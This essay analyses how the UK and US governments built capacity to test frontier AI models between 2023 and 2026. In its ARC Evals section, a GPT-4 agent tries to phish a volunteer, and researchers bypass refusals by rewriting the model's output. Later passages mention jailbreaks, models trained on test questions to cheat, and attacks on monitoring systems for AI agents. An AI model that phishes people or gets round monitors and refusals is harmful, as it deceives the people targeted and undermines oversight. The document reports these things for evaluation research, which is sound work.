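The agents completed nine of the 48 runs and partly completed three. In a failed attempt to phish a volunteer, the GPT-4 agent researched a different person with the same name, wrote a personalized email based on that research and built a fake Harvard login page that would not have convinced anyone. It then got stuck trying to sign up for web hosting. The researchers intercepted any emails that the agents sent.

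The researchers also overrode refusals. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, a researcher replaced that sentence with one saying that it would make a plan, and the model usually continued. The phishing run needed ten such changes, about 6 percent of the agent's actions. This was an easy way to tell whether a model was unwilling or unable to do a task without using a version that lacked safety training.

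Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were far from able to replicate and adapt on their own. The researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than surviving in the real world, so the agents' failure on most of them is fairly convincing evidence for that conclusion. But they wrote that better scaffolding, fine-tuning or a larger model could change the result, and that their tests did not set an upper limit on GPT-4's abilities. ARC Evals said it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative.

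With nearly the same scaffolding, the early version of GPT-4 completed one task and the released version completed four. Further training seems to have made the released version a better agent. The size of the difference is uncertain because the released version could also handle longer texts and each agent had only one attempt per task. Still, a tester who saw only the early version would have underestimated the released one.

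Barnes called the tests subjective and expensive, because people had to play the agents' victims and sometimes judge whether a task was complete. She thought developers should spend at least a few percent of a training run's cost on such tests.

### What was still missing

ARC Evals did not test whether models could help make biological weapons. Barnes said her team would have liked to do more on such risks but lacked the capacity. As of early 2023, nobody had validated a public test of biological or cyber misuse by showing that high scores went with real success at causing harm. Validation is difficult because testers cannot ethically ask volunteers to release a pathogen. They have to use a harmless substitute, such as growing a safe microbe, and then show that it requires the same skills.

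Testers also lacked a reliable way to find the most a model could do. ARC Evals had some useful techniques, such as asking the model for several actions and letting a person choose the best, or correcting one kind of mistake to see whether the model then succeeded. If the model then failed at the next step, it was probably far from completing the task. These methods depended on the tester's judgment, so two teams could have reached different results.

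There were few human baselines either. Kinniment and colleagues did not report how long a person would have taken to complete each of the 12 tasks, or how many people would have failed. Without that information, a score of four out of 12 is hard to interpret, because a competent programmer might have completed 11 tasks and an ordinary office worker five.

The last gap concerned contamination, which happens when test questions appear in a model's training data. A model trained on the questions may score well without understanding the subject. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from each test question, picked three random 50-character strings from it and searched the training data for them. If any string appeared, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated and recalculated the score without it.

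About 25 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, were contaminated. Leaving them out lowered GPT-4's score only from 67.0 to 65.6 percent. On the multiple-choice part of the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, 39 percent of the questions were contaminated, and GPT-4's score rose from 76 to 84 percent without them. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall. The results mostly support that, but the method could miss reworded questions, and on some exams few clean questions remained. On one English literature exam, OpenAI found matches for 45 of 55 questions, and GPT-4 scored 60 percent on the other ten, compared with 73 percent on the full exam.

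Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's check for test questions in GPT-4's training data because OpenAI kept the data private. HELM acknowledged only a limited understanding of how much the 30 models it tested had been trained on test questions. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its GPT-4 results because parts of it had accidentally ended up in the training data. Outsiders' best protection was to write new questions and keep them secret, just as NIST kept its face recognition test photographs secret.

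### Testing whether GPT-4 helps an unskilled hacker

In March 2023, the quickest way for an official to test whether GPT-4 gave real help to someone with no hacking skills would have been a set of multiple-choice questions about computer security. These questions would have tested textbook knowledge, which a beginner could already get by reading, so even a score of 85 out of 100 would not have shown that GPT-4 made any difference.

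A more realistic test would have used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text. Security trainers had used them for years, and a program can score them automatically. The official could have had an assistant type in whatever GPT-4 suggested and report back what happened. Competition results show how many human teams solved each exercise, which would have provided a rough baseline. But players often publish their solutions, so these might have been in GPT-4's training data. The official could have reduced this problem by using exercises written after September 2021, when most of that data ended.

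If GPT-4 had solved 12 of 20 beginners' exercises this way, the official would have known that it could guide someone through simple attacks on a practice machine. The assistant's skill could have inflated that figure, because an experienced person would have corrected GPT-4's mistakes without noticing.

The most informative test would have been a trial with real beginners. The official could have recruited volunteers without security training, given half of them GPT-4 and a search engine and the other half only the search engine, and set them all the same legal exercises. The difference between the groups is called uplift:

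uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 20 of 40 people succeeded with GPT-4 and 12 of 40 succeeded without it, the uplift would be 20 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 11 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 41 points, so the official could not have ruled out that GPT-4 made no difference. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would be about 10 to 30 points. Paying 320 volunteers $25 an hour for four hours would have cost $32,000.

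A clear positive result would have justified concern, but the official would still have had to make some large assumptions:

- Real networks have defenders, and an attacker who makes a mistake can get caught.
- Volunteers have an afternoon, while a criminal might persist for months.
- Skill in one area may not carry over to another. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that models' performance varied greatly between different kinds of cyber task.
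- A model that teaches beginners to attack may help defenders just as much.

A negative result would have been even harder to interpret. The volunteers might have given up when GPT-4 refused, even though a criminal could have got past the refusal with a jailbreak copied from the internet. OpenAI also announced plugins on March 23 that would let ChatGPT use outside tools, so the official's result might have been out of date within days.

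With OpenAI's permission, a few engineers and a behavioral scientist could probably have run the trial in two or three months. It would not have settled whether GPT-4 was dangerous, but no public study at the time measured this at all.

### Was query access enough?

Every test in that example needed only query access to GPT-4, and HELM's method also needs only query access to the models it tests. ARC Evals did nearly all its work by sending prompts and reading the replies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that queries let auditors try situations that have not yet occurred, and that query access carries less risk than deeper access.

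Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied what access to models researchers needed in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers, and found that basic queries were enough for many current evaluations, preferably after fine-tuning the model for the task. They also found that research on how models reach their answers needed much more access. Interviewees expected that future evaluations would have to go beyond observing behavior.

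The review of published research probably overstates how well outsiders could evaluate models through queries alone. If nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune GPT-4, no outsider could publish a study that involved fine-tuning it. The interviews partly correct for this, because researchers described projects they had dropped for lack of access.

Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that would let trusted outsiders fine-tune a model, see the probability of each word, keep using a fixed version and compare related models of different sizes. Of these features, GPT-4's API offered only the fixed version in March 2023. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) also recommended access to the base model, before any safety training.

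Casper and colleagues make a stronger case against relying on queries. A tester who only sends queries can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter, and someone who steals the weights could run the model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. They add that the model may have hidden abilities that only fine-tuning brings out.

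Three of Casper's co-authors worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access. Bucknall also co-wrote Casper's paper, so the two papers are not fully independent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also says that current APIs are too limited for much evaluation, but it cites both papers in support. Google, by contrast, told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than accessing its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

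Whether outsiders could measure GPT-4's abilities by querying the public version seems to have depended on the kind of test. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the model's average score across a set of multiple-choice exams as 73.7 percent before its training with human feedback and 74.0 percent afterwards. Someone with access only to the public version could therefore have estimated well what the base model knew, at least on subjects the public version did not refuse to discuss. But further training apparently made a large difference on ARC Evals' tasks, where the model had to act over many steps. Barnes said her team corrected GPT-4's mistakes by hand because it could not fine-tune the model to stop making them.

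Casper and colleagues are right that queries alone can't rule out a dangerous ability. But neither government is publicly known to have run even query-based tests in early 2023. A department could have started with these tests and used the results to argue for more access.

### Which gaps had closed by 2026

Outsiders made the most progress on methods for running tests. By late 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute was using capture-the-flag exercises, chemistry and biology question sets, expert red-teaming, and trials that compared people with and without access to a model. It measured human baselines and used language models to grade open-ended answers after checking their grades against those of experts. It also publicly released its testing software, Inspect. Light automated tests took one to two weeks, including the report, and the most thorough tests took several weeks. Officials who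 wanted to test a model's hacking ability could by then start from existing tasks and tools.

The institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could say it was finding the most a motivated attacker could get from a model. It also considered the science too immature to certify a system as safe. Validating harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks was still a problem. In 2026 the US government began using the National Security Agency's cyber tests to decide which models qualify for early testing. Those tests are classified, so outsiders can't judge whether they are better validated.

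Contamination remains a problem for public benchmarks. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes deliberately training "cheating" models on the test questions from all ten scenarios of HELM-lite, a shorter version of HELM, which was possible because the questions and answers were public. Keeping test questions secret still offers better protection.

Some evaluators now get much deeper access than ARC Evals had. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. One of METR's staff also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. That kind of work needs a company's cooperation and would have been impossible through a public API.

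Such access is not yet routine. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give evaluators adequate resources, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues were still working out what access, information and time should count as adequate. Companies also worry that outsiders with deep access could leak a model or have their computers hacked. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026) reports on the work of a taskforce that RUSI, a defense think tank in London, set up to study those risks.

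## What the first months of building capacity showed

Between June 2023 and early 2024, both governments tried to acquire the inputs they had lacked when GPT-4 came out. How long each input took to get is evidence of why it had been missing. An input that arrived within weeks of a government deciding to get it had probably been missing for lack of money or a mandate, but if it was still short after half a year of trying, the obstacle was harder to remove.

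This reasoning is a little unfair to the governments of early 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made AI safety a public issue by the summer, and some researchers who joined the UK government that summer might have turned down the same job in January.

### From three years of experience to 168

Ian Hogarth tracked the Taskforce's progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. When Hogarth arrived, DSIT had one researcher, with three years of experience. The total passed 50 years after 11 weeks and reached 150 seven weeks later, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) also gives the number of researchers for February 2024.

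| Date | Years of experience | Technical researchers | Partner organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | None announced |
| September 7, 2023 | More than 50 | Not given | 6 named |
| October 30, 2023 | 150 | Not given | 11 |
| February 5, 2024 | 168 | 23 | More than 20 |

A total like this counts one professor with ten years' experience the same as ten people with a year each. It also depends on what counts as frontier AI. If the 23 researchers accounted for all 168 years, they averaged 7.3 years, so the average researcher would have started in about autumn 2016, before OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019. Much of the experience must therefore have been in other kinds of machine learning, which is useful to a tester but is different from working on large language models.

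The total also doesn't show how much time people gave. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who helped plan the research, went back to academia after six months. The Taskforce announced in October that it had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who ran a non-profit called Humane Intelligence, but by February she and the institute had agreed to find other ways to work together. A count of years doesn't show whether anyone on the team had run a dangerous-capability evaluation or could judge an answer about nerve agents.

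The UK had built a team of 23 researchers in under eight months. That number is within the estimated range for OpenAI's own full-time risk evaluators when GPT-4 was released. By May 2024, the team had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024).

The Taskforce did this without special hiring rules. Its appointments followed DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy, and the Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of the department's. It had money, a clear job to offer and the support of the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, who released Ollie Ilott, a senior member of his private office, to run it. Few government teams could expect that support, so the Taskforce's speed shows what was possible for a top priority, not what an ordinary department could have done.

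Senior researchers took longer to recruit. Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the government the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced. In July 2023 a potential recruit told him that he might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. The institute announced the following February that Irving was joining.

### Borrowed methods and computing power

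The Taskforce got its first test methods by working with people who already had some. The partners it named in September included:

- ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 and Claude;
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, whose work for the Taskforce was led by a former head of safety evaluation for OpenAI's Codex;
- the Collective Intelligence Project, whose two founders came on secondment to design tests of social effects;
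- the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that would connect the Taskforce with other researchers.

It was also working with Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and the think tank RAND. By the end of October it had added Gryphon Scientific, which specialized in biosecurity; Apollo Research, which looked for deceptive behavior in models; and Faculty, whose chief executive had sat on the AI Council.

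Either government could have approached several of these organizations in early 2023. But the organizations could supply only existing methods, which did not include a validated test of whether a model could help with biological weapons.

The Taskforce presented its first results at the AI Safety Summit on November 1, in ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. A demonstration can show ministers that a model can do something, but it is less useful for measuring how often the model succeeds or for ruling out an ability. In February the institute was still working with its partners to build a set of evaluations.

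Computing power for testing was easier to arrange. Downing Street's 10DS team was already helping with it by September, though the Frontier AI Taskforce did not say how many processors this involved.

Larger experiments had to wait for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs planned for the University of Bristol. In his October report, Hogarth described a "compute divide" between industry and public researchers, and wrote that the new investments fundamentally changed the projects his team could take on. This claim was premature, since in the same report he was still describing what Isambard-AI would be "when built." The machine mattered more for research on how models work than for the tests the Taskforce needed first.

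### Eight months from promise to testing

Getting access to unreleased models took much longer than making the first hires. Three companies had promised access in June, and in September the Frontier AI Taskforce described this as a commitment to "deep model access." At the end of October, the Taskforce was still working with the companies to secure it. Nine companies agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. In February 2024, 34 weeks after the first promise, Hogarth reported that pre-release testing had begun.

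He did not name the models or say whether the testers could fine-tune them. That April, Politico found that most leading developers had still not let the institute test their models before release, which is compatible with his statement if one or two companies had cooperated. The Taskforce had a mandate, a budget and researchers by then, so a lack of these does not explain the delay.

### NIST's "almost impossible deadline"

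The US government gave NIST a mandate before giving it any money. President Biden's order of October 2023 placed 150 requirements on federal agencies, and Axios (2024) reported that NIST had the heaviest load. Most of NIST's tasks were due within 270 days, by July 26, 2024, according to its *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

NIST's Elham Tabassi called this "an almost impossible deadline" at a conference in December. She later told the Associated Press that she had quickly added that NIST had faced such challenges before and was not starting from scratch, since its working group on generative AI had been meeting since June. NIST released four publications on the day of the deadline. A small team could evidently write guidance on testing quickly when told to, but producing the tests themselves is much harder.

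The US AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2023, had no budget of its own. Chowdhury called it an "unfunded mandate" in an interview with VentureBeat and contrasted it with the UK's Taskforce. On January 5, 2024, two Republican and two Democratic senators asked the Senate's appropriators for $10 million. According to their letter (U.S. Senate, 2024), NIST would use part of the money to add experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation. NIST had already needed such experts in March 2023.

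Congress agreed to give the institute "up to $10 million," which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer called a strong down payment in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. The UK had given its Taskforce £100 million, roughly 12 times as much, almost a year earlier. Congress also cut NIST's total research budget that year, so the institute's money came from a smaller total.

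NIST also began asking for much more money. In March 2023 it sought an extra $5 million for AI. A year later it sought an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). In July 2024 the AI Safety Institute also received money from the Technology Modernization Fund, a central pot for improving government technology. *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* (Nihill and Alder, 2024) puts the total at $13.8 million, shared with an Energy Department project. The institute's need for this money shows that its budget was not secure.

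### The House committee's letter

Some members of Congress doubted that AI safety research was ready for more money. In December 2023, Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans for research grants through the new institute, particularly a partnership with RAND. They complained that NIST had not announced a competition for the grants. They also wrote that AI safety findings were "often self-referential" and had received too little criticism from subject matter experts, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions.

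The criticism of the science was largely fair. ARC Evals had given each agent one attempt at each task, and the best-known tests came from a small circle of companies and non-profits whose members often worked together. But weak methods were a poor reason to keep NIST out of the field, because the agency had decades of practice making measurements that outsiders could check. As for the complaint about competition, an open competition would have made the choice of partners easier to defend but would have taken longer. The UK had announced its work with RAND within 11 weeks, while NIST was still exploring a competitive process in January.

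### Lack of will or lack of capacity

The Taskforce's first report quoted two remarks, one from Eric Schmidt that blamed a lack of capacity and one from Sam Altman that blamed a lack of will. Altman had also asked, "Why don't you ask the government why they aren't doing these things." Hogarth replied that Schmidt's claim "cannot be true" if society was to cope with the technology. His reply gives a reason to hire experts, but it isn't evidence that the government had any.

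The report presented Altman's remark, from a *Financial Times* article, as being about leadership on innovation. He was making a similar case in public that June. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (Phartiyal, 2023) quotes him as favoring "some nationally funded AI effort." His complaint therefore seems to have been that governments were not developing AI, and it applies only loosely to their failure to test it. It also suited OpenAI for people to ask why governments had done so little.

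Even so, his explanation fits several of the missing inputs. The UK created an institution, funded it, found enough processors and hired its first researchers within 11 weeks of Hogarth's arrival, under existing rules. It could probably have done most of this a year earlier if ministers had wanted to. In the US, a lack of will describes Congress's treatment of NIST's budget well. It fits NIST itself less well, because the agency had asked for AI testbeds before ChatGPT existed.

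Lack of capacity explains the shortage of senior researchers and reliable methods better than lack of will does. Ministers could not have ended either shortage by announcing a budget, and AI developers also lacked good tests for many of the same risks. Some of the lack of will probably resulted from the lack of capacity, because a government with almost no experts has few people to warn ministers that it needs more.

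The UK government still depended on AI companies, including OpenAI, for access to unreleased models after it had the will to evaluate them by June 2023 and the researchers by September, so a lack of either does not explain the dependence.

### Government testing in 2025 and 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on December 18, 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). By then the institute had evaluated more than 30 models. It had previously shared its results mainly with companies and other parts of government. According to the report, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete a task normally requiring more than ten years' experience. The UK government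 could now measure this trend, which neither it nor the US government is known to have been measuring when GPT-4 came out.

In February 2025, Fortune (2025) described the US institute as effectively finished after reports that the Trump administration would fire up to 500 NIST staff. The institute survived, and that June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

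On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it models with reduced or no safeguards, experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. An official who wanted to know in March 2023 whether GPT-4 could help build a weapon would have needed almost exactly this combination of access, expertise and secure settings.

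The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That September, Altman called the government's review of GPT-6 Astra a "productive process," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), but approval from the company under review is weak evidence that the review was demanding.

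The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has argued that expertise in frontier AI stayed in a few companies. CAISI's search for a director suggests that this is still a problem. In 2026, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job. He lost it after four days, reportedly because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

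Chowdhury had welcomed the decision to put the institute in NIST because career staff were "not at the whims of whoever is in power." In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, by then renamed again, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.
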